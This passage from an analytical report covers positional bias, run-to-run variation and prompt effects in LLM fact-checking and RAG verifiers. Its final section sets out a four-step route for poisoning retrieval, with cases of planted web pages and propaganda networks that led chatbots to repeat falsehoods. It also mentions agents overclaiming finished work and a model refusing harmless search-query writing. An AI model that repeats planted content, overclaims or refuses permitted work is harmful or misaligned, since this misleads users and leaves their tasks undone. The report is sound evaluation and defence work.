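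One of the questions was when the United States last hosted the Olympics. The second passage mentioned the 2002 Winter Games in Salt Lake City, which is the right answer. A hard distractor listed only the Summer Games. The model answered 1996 when the distractor was in fifth place, but 2002 when the researchers moved it to third.

Cuconasu and colleagues then used real search results for 1,500 questions. Better search methods returned more passages with the answer, but also more hard distractors. With embedding search and a reranker, 65.5 per cent of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten results, compared with 50.5 per cent for BM25 alone. They put the top five passages in five different orders. Two of these orders used the results of the earlier experiment to place the top-ranked passages either where a relevant passage helps most or where a distractor does least harm.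 The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Search order | Reversed | Random | Most helpful positions | Least harmful positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No order was significantly better or worse than a random one. Cuconasu and colleagues explain that the top results include both the most useful passages and the most misleading ones, so moving them to favourable positions increases the influence of both, and the effects cancel out. An earlier version of the paper, *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), also reports tests with ten passages. In those tests, one designed order did significantly better than random order (71.0 against 68.9 per cent), but with so many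 comparisons, a single significant result could be due to chance.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) offers some support using a different measure, an estimate of how much each passage contributed to an answer. When the researchers shuffled the passages in fairly short prompts, the contributions were spread evenly. When the passages were in ranked order and the prompt mentioned the ranking, the first ones contributed more, which is reasonable if the search ranked them well.

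These results apply less directly to fact-checking. Cuconasu and colleagues tested questions with short factual answers and left fact verification to future work. Their passages came from Wikipedia and were at most about 256 tokens long, so a prompt with five of them is roughly a tenth as long as AIC CTU's. The models could also answer many of the questions without any passages. Llama-3.3-70B got 92 per cent of the TriviaQA questions right this way, so the order of the passages could hardly matter much there.

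In the same table, the search engine's own order, which most systems use, scored lowest or joint lowest for all four models. Reversing it raised accuracy for every model, by up to 2.8 points. The prompt put the question after the passages, so reversing them moved the top result to the end, next to the question. In some of the experiments on conflicting sources, later evidence had more influence. The evidence that reversing helps is weak because most of the gaps are small and all the comparisons use the same questions.

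A more basic limitation is that the table doesn't give flip rates, so readers can't tell how many answers changed the way the Olympics answer did.

### Thirty-one reordered packets

Pavlíček and colleagues set out to study retrieval, but one of their experiments also provides a comparison of evidence order that uses claims and verdicts. They gave each of 100 AVeriTeC claims its own evidence store, containing only the annotators' question-answer pairs for that claim. The stores held 2.8 pairs on average, so nearly everything fitted into the packet. Turning off the reranker reordered 31 packets and changed the contents of only one.

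Accuracy was 65.0 per cent with the reranker and 61.0 per cent without it. Removing the reranker corrected one verdict and spoiled five. The exact form of McNemar's test treats these six changes as coin tosses. Of the 64 possible sequences, 14 have at least five results the same, so

p = (1 + 6 + 6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

The comparison was too small to settle whether the four-point difference was real. A difference this large would occur by chance more than one time in five. All six changes would have had to go the same way to reach significance (p = 0.03). The same proportions in 200 claims, with two verdicts corrected and ten spoiled, would give a p of about 0.04.

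Order also had little chance to affect the verdicts. Most packets held only two or three short answers, written by people who were trying to settle the claim, and 68 of the 100 packets didn't change. If all six verdicts that switched between right and wrong came from the 31 reordered packets, about one in five of those packets' verdicts switched. That would be a large effect, but some of the six switches may have had nothing to do with order.

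### Identical prompts, different verdicts

Pavlíček and colleagues know this because they ran the standard version of their system, which uses the reranker, a second time. Its AVeriTeC packets were identical to those in the comparison above. The verifier received the same prompt for all 293 claims from the three datasets but returned a different verdict for 20. On the full evidence collections, discussed below, 292 prompts were identical and 32 verdicts changed. The table compares these repeats with the change of order.

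| What changed | Dataset and store | Claims | Right at first | Right afterwards | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker off | AVeriTeC, small | 100 | 65 | 61 | 5 | 1 |
| Nothing | AVeriTeC, small | 100 | 65 | 64 | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | FEVER, small | 100 | 81 | 80 | 3 | 2 |
| Nothing | FEVER 2.0, small | 93 | 69 | 68 | 2 | 1 |
| Nothing | AVeriTeC, full | 100 | 36 | 38 | 3 | 5 |
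| Nothing | FEVER, full | 100 | 62 | 66 | 0 | 4 |
| Nothing | FEVER 2.0, full | 93 | 53 | 48 | 7 | 2 |

On the small AVeriTeC stores, changing the order switched six verdicts between right and wrong, while rerunning the same system switched three. On the full FEVER collection, rerunning the unchanged system raised accuracy by four points. Pavlíček and colleagues conclude that differences of up to four points between versions are not, on their own, evidence that one is better.

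These changes are surprising because the researchers had set the model's temperature to zero, so it should always choose the most probable next token. Part of the explanation may be that computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together and split the calculations across many processor cores, which can produce such differences between runs. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes after that can change too.

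It remains uncertain why the Ostrava system's replies varied between repeated runs. The server had been reloading the model about a hundred times an hour, and its logs showed that it was reusing stored work from earlier prompts. When Pavlíček and colleagues kept one copy of the model loaded, most of the variation disappeared. In another test, two consecutive runs on 714 new claims gave identical replies. How much replies vary between runs therefore depends on the installation as well as the model, so developers have to measure it on their own system.

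Stronger models also vary when given identical inputs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had been honest about leaving a review incomplete. It judged each of 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 per cent of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had falsely claimed to have finished or had merely failed to mention the gap. A fact-checker may vary similarly on claims near the border between "refuted" and "not enough information".

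*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding errors matter less when a model's probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In the health experiment, Qwen3-8B gave opposite answers about exercise and cholesterol when the order changed, with almost complete confidence both times, so rounding errors are unlikely to have caused the reversal.

### How to test for an order effect

Identical prompts can produce different verdicts, so running each order once and counting the changed verdicts will overstate the effect of order. The results show an effect of order only if verdicts change more often between different orders than between repeated runs of the same order.

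Suppose a verifier calls a claim refuted 90 per cent of the time with the evidence in order A and 60 per cent of the time in order B, and otherwise answers "not enough information". Two runs in order A will disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and two runs in order B will disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), for an average of 33 per cent. A run in order A and a run in order B will disagree 42 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), and only the 9 points above that average are due to order.

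For independent runs and any number of possible verdicts, the general formula is

excess flip rate = ½ × sum over verdicts of (probability in order A − probability in order B)²

The excess is zero only if both orders give every verdict the same probability. Because the differences are squared, small shifts are hard to detect. In the example, a 30-point shift produces 9 extra flips per 100 comparisons, but a 10-point shift would produce only 1.

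A test along these lines would have five steps:

1. **Fix the packets.** Save the passages for each claim and change only their order. Any shortening has to happen first, because a system that cuts off long packets could otherwise drop different text in each order.
2. **Choose several orders.** These should include the system's usual order, its reverse and a few random ones.
3. **Repeat every order.** Run each prompt at least twice, and preferably three times, on the same installation. Mix the orders together so that a change in the server's state doesn't affect only one of them.
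4. **Count flips between orders and within them.** Use the model's own verdicts, before any automatic checks overrule them, and subtract the average flip rate within orders from the flip rate between orders.
5. **Report accuracy separately.** Use McNemar's test to see whether one order is better overall.

*Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, ran every input three times and reported the share of claims that received the same verdict each time. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compared reordering with repetition, although it reordered the answer options instead of the evidence. On each of three datasets, reordering moved the models' probabilities at least three times as far as repeating the request did.

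Two orders are usually too few to show whether a model's answer depends on order. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a model that chooses from a list of options and found that two random orders exposed 56 per cent of the unstable questions with five options and 48 per cent of those with twelve. Four orders exposed 92 and 82 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted a question as unstable only if its answer changed somewhere in the five or six orders tried. That is a small sample of the possible orders, since even eight passages can be arranged in 40,320 ways.

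The number of claims matters as well. Pavlíček and colleagues calculate that when 20 verdicts switch between right and wrong, the split must be at least 15 to 5 for the difference to be significant under McNemar's test. Mistakes in the datasets add uncertainty. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 apparent errors by fact-checking systems, and both classed 38 per cent as annotation mistakes or debatable cases. They advise treating accuracy gaps below about five points as possible noise in the labels. The four-point difference in the Ostrava comparison falls below that limit. Flip rates avoid this problem because counting flips doesn't require knowing the right verdict.

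### Poor retrieval costs more

Usmanova and colleagues also tested how much Claude Opus 4.8 depends on the quality of its evidence. They changed the evidence but kept the prompt the same. The claims came from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, a set of social media claims about the climate that systems check against scientific abstracts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
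|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 69.1 |
| One TF-IDF search | 38.1 | 60.0 |
| Second search when the model asked for it | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Gold evidence | 87.3 | 70.9 |

On AVeriTeC, the model got 51 of the 63 claims right with no evidence, 24 with the results of one simple search and 55 with gold evidence. Poor evidence therefore reduced the number of correct verdicts by 27, and the second search recovered only six of them. Even with such a small sample, a drop of 43 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

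The loss in this test is probably larger than it would be in most systems, because the single search supplied only three passages. Some of the verdicts counted as wrong may also have been sensible, since "not enough evidence" is a reasonable answer when the passages are irrelevant. The model may have scored high without evidence partly because it had seen some of the claims in training. Retrieval helped in another of their tests on the same dataset, AVeriTeC, where passages found with BM25 raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B from 64.0 to 70.8 per cent.

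In the Ostrava system, evidence also affected accuracy more than order did. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with the complete collections, which held 20.8 million Wikipedia passages for FEVER and FEVER 2.0 and about 550,000 web passages per claim for AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell from 81.0 to 62.0 per cent on FEVER, from 74.2 to 57.0 on FEVER 2.0 and from 65.0 to 36.0 on AVeriTeC. These losses of 17 to 29 points are several times the four-point difference from switching off the reranker.

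Missing evidence explains only part of the loss. On the two Wikipedia datasets, the system did about as well as before on claims that had gold evidence, with 101 of 128 right in both settings. Almost all of the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information", where correct verdicts fell from 49 to 14 out of 65. For 39 of these 65 claims, the small store contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. In the full collection, the search found related pages, and the verifier usually reached a decisive verdict from them.

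On AVeriTeC, the move to full collections also replaced the annotators' short answers with ordinary web text, which is harder to use. Correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13 even among the 39 claims for which the collection held every page the annotators had cited. However, only six of those claims had all their cited pages in the packet, so most still lacked part of their evidence.

A developer with limited time should usually improve the search before adjusting the order, because rearranging a packet can't supply a missing fact. Cuconasu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and add that models should become better at resisting distractors.

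### When the average stays level

About one in nine of the Ostrava system's verdicts changed between the two runs on the full collections, although its overall accuracy barely moved. It got 151 of the 293 claims right in the first run and 152 in the second. Ten verdicts went from right to wrong, 11 went from wrong to right, and another 11 changed from one wrong outcome to another. Comparing only the totals would miss almost all of these changes.

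Reordering can have the same result. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026) studied rerankers that score many passages together in one prompt, so that the order of the candidates can affect their scores. (The Ostrava reranker avoids this by scoring each passage separately.) They trained five such rerankers, which differed by no more than 0.010 on a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. But when they shuffled the candidates, the sets of passages that a reranker kept overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, depending on the reranker, where 1 would mean identical sets. For four training methods designed to reduce the effect of order, a model that answered questions from the top-ranked passages gave different answers after two different shuffles between 12.5 and 16.4 per cent of the time. The verifier in such a system could therefore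 receive different evidence because of an ordering that its user never sees.

A model can even lose its overall preference for certain positions and still change its answers about as often when the order changes. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) tested this by rearranging the options in multiple-choice questions. When a Llama model reasoned before answering, its accuracy became much more even across positions, with the spread falling from 5.56 to 0.81. But its flip rate, the share of answers that changed when the options were rearranged, fell only from 54.7 to 53.3 per cent.

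Average accuracy is the right measure for choosing between two systems that will check thousands of claims, because correct verdicts on some claims can make up for errors on others. It doesn't help a reader who only wants to know whether Paul Pogba has quit the French team, since correct verdicts on other people's claims don't make up for a wrong one on this claim. The reader receives one verdict, from one run with the evidence in one order, and usually can't tell whether a different order would have changed it.

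A system is also likely to be wrong about the claims whose verdicts change. In the tests reported in *Maya a1*, the base model averaged 41.6 per cent accuracy on questions whose answers changed with the order of the options and 78.6 per cent on the rest. Those were not fact-checking questions, but if verdicts behave similarly, a changed verdict is a useful warning that the system may be wrong about that claim, though detecting the change takes more than one run.

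## Which other parts of the prompt can change a verdict?

Nearly every part of the prompt that researchers have varied can change some verdicts, including the reply format, label order, task wording and source descriptions. The effects of wording and labels are well established because several studies found them in different models and tasks, although some models hardly react. The evidence on source descriptions and on the prompt that guides the search comes from one study each.

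### A reply that contradicts itself

One FEVER claim in the Ostrava tests was that Labor Day cannot honour what workers have done for the country's prosperity. The search found the Wikipedia sentence that says it does. Pavlíček and colleagues report that the verifier marked this passage as refuting the claim and reached the same conclusion in its written reasoning, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A program then looked for a passage that backed this verdict, found none, and changed the verdict to "not enough information". The user got a wrong verdict even though the search and the reasoning were correct.

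This can happen because the verifier returns a form with several fields. Besides the verdict, it gives a stance and a confidence for each passage, the passages it relied on, the share of the claim that the evidence covers, and a justification. The program applies four rules to the form:

- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the verifier marked the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
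- "Supported" also requires the verifier to report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- "Conflicting evidence" requires passages on both sides, and passages on both sides require that verdict.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "announced", a second call to the model checks whether the passages establish who said what and when.

A verdict that breaks a rule becomes "not enough information". With the small evidence stores, the rules changed 24 of 293 verdicts:

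| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Reporting words | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The rule about reporting words did the most damage, partly because a crude word list triggers it. It treated a claim about Nigeria, "35% of revenue goes to states", as a report of someone's words because "states" can be a verb.

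Almost all the harm was on AVeriTeC, where the rules reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, a larger loss than the four points from reordering the evidence for the same claims. The rules made nine correct verdicts wrong and corrected three, a split that chance could produce (p ≈ 0.15 under McNemar's test). With the full web collections, they made 14 correct AVeriTeC verdicts wrong and corrected one, which is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001).

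Several models produce contradictions like the Labor Day one. In a separate test, ten models judged identical packets, and eight of them sometimes gave one verdict while marking the passages as supporting the opposite one. In 19 of the 27 such cases, the markings pointed to the right verdict. A program that took its verdict from the markings would therefore have done better than one that abstained.

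The layout of the form may contribute to these contradictions. Pavlíček and colleagues mention replies that began with a verdict but reached the length limit before the reasoning had settled on one. AIC CTU's prompt puts the reasoning first and the verdict last. Neither team tried both layouts with the same verifier, so the layout's role is a guess.

Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend dropping the rules, since even a correct verdict is of little use to a reader if no passage supports it. But the rules' effect varied across the ten models, from four correct verdicts gained to fifteen lost, so a developer who changes the model has to test the rules again. The model that lost fifteen often reported low coverage alongside a correct verdict.

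### The order and lettering of the labels

Most prompts list the permitted verdicts, sometimes with a letter for each. Such lists can strongly influence a model's choice when nothing else does. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick one of four meaningless codes (ZK, MP, RV or QT). A version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable replies, wherever it appeared in the list. xAI's Grok 3 picked the first code listed all 50 times.

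Satla and Nagaraj then gave 41 model versions 60 reasoning questions with definite answers. They changed either the labels of the options or their order, and also repeated the original prompt unchanged to measure how much answers varied between runs. The table shows how many more answers per 100 changed after each edit than after an exact repeat.

| Model versions | New labels | New order |
|---|---|---|
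| 18 versions, temperature zero | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 further versions, temperature zero | 11.8 | 16.6 |
| 13 versions, temperature not specified | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The thirteen steady versions differ from the others in both model and setting, so the setting may not be the reason they are steady. For the others, accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. On the 50 questions with the clearest answers, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 39 right with both the old and new labels, but 11 of its answers changed. When the test was repeated exactly, four changed.

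Labels can also change the kind of mistake a model makes. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that decide whether a text breaks a content policy, and swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Before the swap, Google's Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26 per cent of the acceptable texts in one set and missed 6 per cent of the violations. After it, the model wrongly flagged 4 per cent and missed 46 per cent. Rewording the policy barely affected this model on the same texts, but on another set it reduced the share of acceptable texts that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged from 97 to 49 per cent.

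Option order and lettering had little effect on most of the newer models in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was the main exception. It favoured the first option by up to 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely, but the last by up to 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no.

Fact-checking differs from reasoning questions and content moderation, but all three involve the same sort of choice from a short list. If a verifier's prompt offers "A. supported" and "B. refuted", swapping the letters is an easy way to test whether they affect the verdict.

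The effect of the number of labels is harder to assess, because studies that offer different numbers of labels also use different claims. Two results for Llama-3.1-8B, both obtained without evidence, suggest that it may matter. When Bernardelle and colleagues allowed only "supports" and "refutes", the model judged 62 per cent of the FEVEROUS claims correctly. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) offered four verdicts on 500 AVeriTeC claims, and the model answered "not enough evidence" to 235 of them. With only two labels, the model has to guess when it is uncertain, and some of those guesses will be right.

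### The wording of the task

The broadest comparison of prompt wording for fact-checking is Serafeimidi's (2025) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models*. It tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B with eight prompt styles, six from earlier research and two new, while keeping the evidence fixed. The plainest prompt contained the claim, the evidence and the question "Thoughts?" Others told the model to act as an expert fact-checker, to think step by step, to break the claim into questions, or to list three arguments for and three against it. One included worked examples.

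On 350 PolitiFact claims about numbers, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.4 per cent when it first had to state how the evidence related to the claim, and 54.9 per cent when it had to break the claim into questions. Breaking the claim into questions was the worst style for both models, and Llama scored 49.7 per cent with it. Llama did best, at 58.9 per cent, when told to act as an expert fact-checker. On 150 HOVER claims, worked examples were best for both GPT-4o-mini (65.3 per cent) and Llama (63.3 per cent). Llama's score fell to 38.0 per cent when it had to list arguments for and against the claim.

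With 150 claims, sampling error is about four points either way, so a 25-point gap is not chance. But 38 per cent is lower than guessing between two labels would give, which suggests that the model had problems besides misreading the evidence. Serafeimidi reports that Llama often failed to follow complicated instructions and to use the required format. The style that breaks the claim into questions also has a design flaw, because its final step shows the model the questions and its own answers but not the original evidence, so the model can't correct an earlier mistake.

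Six of GPT-4o-mini's eight scores on the PolitiFact claims were above 63 per cent, so most of the sensible wordings worked about equally well for this model. Each prompt was run only once in the thesis, so small gaps between styles may just be variation between runs.

Serafeimidi found a much larger effect from adding "This claim is considered False" to the prompts, including those for claims with a different correct label. In most prompt styles, GPT-4o-mini then gave the suggested wrong verdict 47 to 73 per cent of the time, and Llama did so 38 to 68 per cent of the time, though some of these answers would have been wrong anyway. Suggesting "True" misled the models much less. Only the style with worked examples and the style that breaks the claim into questions kept the rate for "False" below 30 per cent in both models.

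There was little sign of this in the explanations. Another language model rated how faithful they were to the evidence, and in most styles the ratings changed by no more than 0.1 on a five-point scale after the misleading suggestion. If a system passes one model's provisional verdict to a second model for checking, the second model could likewise justify that verdict instead of checking it.

An instruction can also change which question a model answers. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026), ten models had to confirm what a user believed. In some replies, the models instead checked whether the belief was true and answered on that basis. Telling them not to fact-check raised their accuracy, even for true beliefs.

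Fact-checking prompts often leave the standard of proof unstated. In the Ostrava tests, the verifier abstained on 15 claims even though it had complete gold evidence. For example, it abstained on the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* was a horror film, because it did not treat a passage calling it a science-fiction film as a refutation. It also abstained on claims from satirical websites, because the evidence covered the claims' origin but did not mention the supposed event. Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that a prompt could state which inferences are allowed. They have not tested this, and their account of the 15 cases relies on categories that Claude proposed and no person independently checked.

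A prompt's wording can change accuracy by ten points or more. In *RAG-Stress*, the rate at which systems adopted false answers differed by about ten points between the strict and soft instructions. But no single style has performed best across models and datasets.

### The prompt behind the search

In some systems, a prompt influences the verdict before the verifier receives anything. HerO, which came second in the 2024 AVeriTeC contest, prompts a language model to write imaginary fact-checking articles about the claim and uses them as search queries. These articles can help retrieve real ones because they contain words that the claim lacks, but they can also misdirect the search.

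Bakke and Heggelund tested this with a smaller version of HerO on 500 claims. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for supporting, refuting, or balanced articles about each claim. One claim was that Sean Connery wrote to Steve Jobs refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. The supporting prompt produced a passage saying that, according to a biography of Jobs, Apple had approached Connery. The refuting prompt produced one that began by calling the story a popular myth.

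They compared the retrieved documents with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

documents in both lists / documents in at least one list

The similarity between the document lists was 0.42 for the supporting and refuting prompts, and 0.56 for the refuting and balanced ones. Bakke and Heggelund say that about half of the documents were unique to each prompt, which slightly overstates the difference. If two lists are equally long, a similarity of 0.42 means they share 59 per cent of their documents, and 0.56 means they share 72 per cent.

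The verdict totals changed much less. With the supporting prompt, the share of claims judged "supported" rose by 4 percentage points and the share judged "refuted" fell by 4. With the other two prompts, no label's share changed by more than 0.8 points. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict step is remarkably robust to differences in the evidence.

That conclusion goes too far, because totals don't show how many individual verdicts changed. One refuted claim linked the American politician Matt Gaetz to a company's fraud settlement. The system correctly called it refuted with the refuting and balanced prompts, but answered "conflicting evidence" with the supporting prompt and "not enough evidence" with HerO's original one. Comparing the flip rate between prompts with the flip rate between identical runs would show how common such cases are.

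Llama also refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, but refused to write a refuting article for only two. For example, it replied that it could not assist when asked to support the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Refusing is reasonable if someone wants to publish the article, but here the text was used only as a search query, and a refusal makes a poor query. A system that searches for evidence on both sides could therefore search less effectively for supporting evidence on its most sensitive claims.

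### What the prompt tells the model about its sources

When sources disagree, a human checker asks who published them. Ge and colleagues tested whether a verifier does better when the prompt describes the publishers. Their dataset, CONFACT, has 611 claims for which a Google search returned some pages that GPT-4 classified as supporting and others that it classified as refuting. They turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and gave the five best-matching paragraphs to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In some versions of the prompt, each paragraph came with a description of its publisher based on Media Bias/Fact Check. For the Pogba claim, such a description would include the warning attached to Mehr.

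The right answer is "no" for 486 of the 611 questions, so a program that always said "no" would be 79.5 per cent accurate. Ge and colleagues therefore also report macro-F1. The F1 score for one answer, say "yes", is

2 × correct "yes" answers / ("yes" answers given + questions where "yes" is right)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a system that neglects the rarer answer gets a low score. The table lists accuracy first and macro-F1 second, both as percentages.

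| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71.4 / 66.1 | 78.4 / – | 77.6 / 70.8 |
| Majority vote | 79.9 / 46.0 | 79.7 / 45.9 | 79.5 / 45.8 |
| Step by step | 77.6 / 68.5 | 72.3 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 71.5 |
| Direct answer, sources described | 73.2 / 68.0 | 79.2 / 70.5 | 79.9 / 73.1 |
| Step by step, sources described | 78.1 / 68.3 | 71.9 / 67.8 | 76.9 / 73.9 |

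(The dash replaces a published figure of 45.96, which must be a misprint because no set of answers could produce it at that accuracy.)

For the majority vote, the model answered the question separately from each paragraph, and the most common answer became the verdict. This gave Llama its highest accuracy in the table but by far its lowest macro-F1. Both scores are possible only if the verdict was "yes" for two questions, both correctly, and "no" for the other 609. The F1 score for "yes" is then 2 × 2 / (2 + 125) = 0.03, the score for "no" is 2 × 486 / (609 + 486) = 0.89, and the average is 0.46. Accuracy was still high because "no" is the correct answer to most questions in the dataset.

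Ge and colleagues blame the vote's weakness on misleading sources outnumbering reliable ones, but that can't easily explain why the vote hardly ever came out "yes". A likelier reason is that many single paragraphs don't settle the question and the models answered "no" by default, though the published scores can't confirm this.

Describing the sources raised both scores when models answered directly, by about one to two points where the figures allow a comparison. When models reasoned step by step, only Mistral clearly gained. Ge and colleagues report a ten-point improvement in F1 for Llama, but the gain on these claims is at most 3.2 points when the same method is compared with and without descriptions. With 611 questions, gains of this size could be partly due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning alone changed accuracy more, raising Llama's by six points and lowering Qwen-2's by six.

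Using the same credibility information to rank the paragraphs worked worse. When Ge and colleagues added a credibility score to each paragraph's relevance score, Llama's accuracy on direct answers fell from 71.4 to 67.8 per cent. The most trustworthy publisher doesn't always have the most useful paragraph. A description in the prompt at least leaves the evidence in place for the verifier to weigh.

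Satla and Nagaraj found a similarly small effect from naming the author of an answer. Models rated the same text about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another model. In a separate test, 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer, no matter which author the prompt named. A source label can therefore change how favourably a model rates a text without changing its final decision.

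### When the evidence contradicts what the model knows

Sometimes the evidence conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, built a test called PAVE for this situation. They first asked each model about a claim several times without evidence and counted it as confident if its verdict was the same every time. They then supplied evidence that GPT-4o had falsified if that verdict was right, and the gold evidence if it was wrong. The table shows how often each model kept a confident verdict that was right and corrected one that was wrong.

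| Model | Kept a right verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given gold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 40.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.0% | 30.8% |

GPT-4o-mini abandoned a right verdict about 60 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only about 25 per cent of the time. The false evidence may be clearer than the genuine evidence, though, because GPT-4o wrote the false versions to contradict the original, while genuine evidence often requires some inference.

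Earlier research also found that models are less likely to follow evidence that contradicts strong prior knowledge. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured the strength of that knowledge by asking a model seven rewordings of a question and comparing its answers. The more consistent the answers were, the more often the model kept to them when a short text contradicted them. Models followed the contrary evidence more often when it was given in several paraphrases than when it was repeated word for word or made more detailed.

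A prompt can tell the model how to resolve a conflict between the evidence and its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues tested two such instructions. One tells the model to assess the evidence's reliability before answering, and the other tells it to compare the evidence with its own knowledge step by step. They also tested a method in which a program chooses the verdict. The program samples the model's verdict five times with the evidence and five times without it, and measures how much the probabilities vary in each set. It uses the verdict based on the evidence unless the probabilities vary clearly less without the evidence. The scores below are percentages that average each model's accuracy with correct evidence and with incorrect evidence.

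| Model | Assess the evidence first | Compare step by step | Program chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.7 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.4 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 21.4 | 63.0 |
| Phi-4 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.2 | 35.6 | 62.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.7 | 14.6 | 57.1 |

Of the two instructions, the one that worked better for Gemini worked far worse for Qwen3-32B. Scores near 20 per cent are so far below guessing that many of those replies probably contained no usable verdict. If so, the prompts differ partly in whether a model can follow them, as with Llama and the complicated styles in the Delft thesis. The program's results were much more even but not very high, since a verifier that accepted whatever evidence it received would score about 50 per cent on this measure.

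Sun and colleagues also tested claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that happened after the models' training ended, keeping only claims that the models had got wrong without evidence. Given the right evidence, Llama-3-8B corrected 95 per cent of its confident errors, DeepSeek-V3 47 per cent and Phi-4 24 per cent. Every claim in this part of the test was true, so a model that accepted any report would have scored just as well as Llama. In the main test, false evidence misled Llama more often than any other model. A checker dealing with a rumour like the one about Pogba needs a verifier that can also reject false reports of new events, which this part of the test did not measure.

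## Could someone spreading disinformation exploit the order of evidence?

Possibly, but in most of the relevant tests, getting false material into the packet at all mattered more than getting it into a good position. Someone who wanted to exploit order would have to complete four steps:

1. Publish false material where a search can find it.
2. Get the search to rank it highly enough to enter the packet.
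3. Get it into a position to which the verifier gives extra weight.
4. Change the verdict as a result.

Each step has some evidence behind it, but nobody appears to have demonstrated the whole chain against a working fact-checker.

### Publishing and being found

In February 2024, a French government agency exposed Pravda, a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and seems to be aimed more at AI systems than at human readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model, cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses. The chatbots may have picked up some of those stories elsewhere, so this figure doesn't measure the network's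 influence.

Citations are more direct evidence. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te. Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false claim about the petition and cited AmigoNews, one of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government.

BBC journalist Thomas Germain used a harmless lie to complete every step except the third. His article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how OpenAI's and Google's products came to name him as the tech journalist who could eat the most hot dogs, based on a page on his own website. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, Futurism reports. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so the page had almost no competition. It therefore didn't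 need a favourable position.

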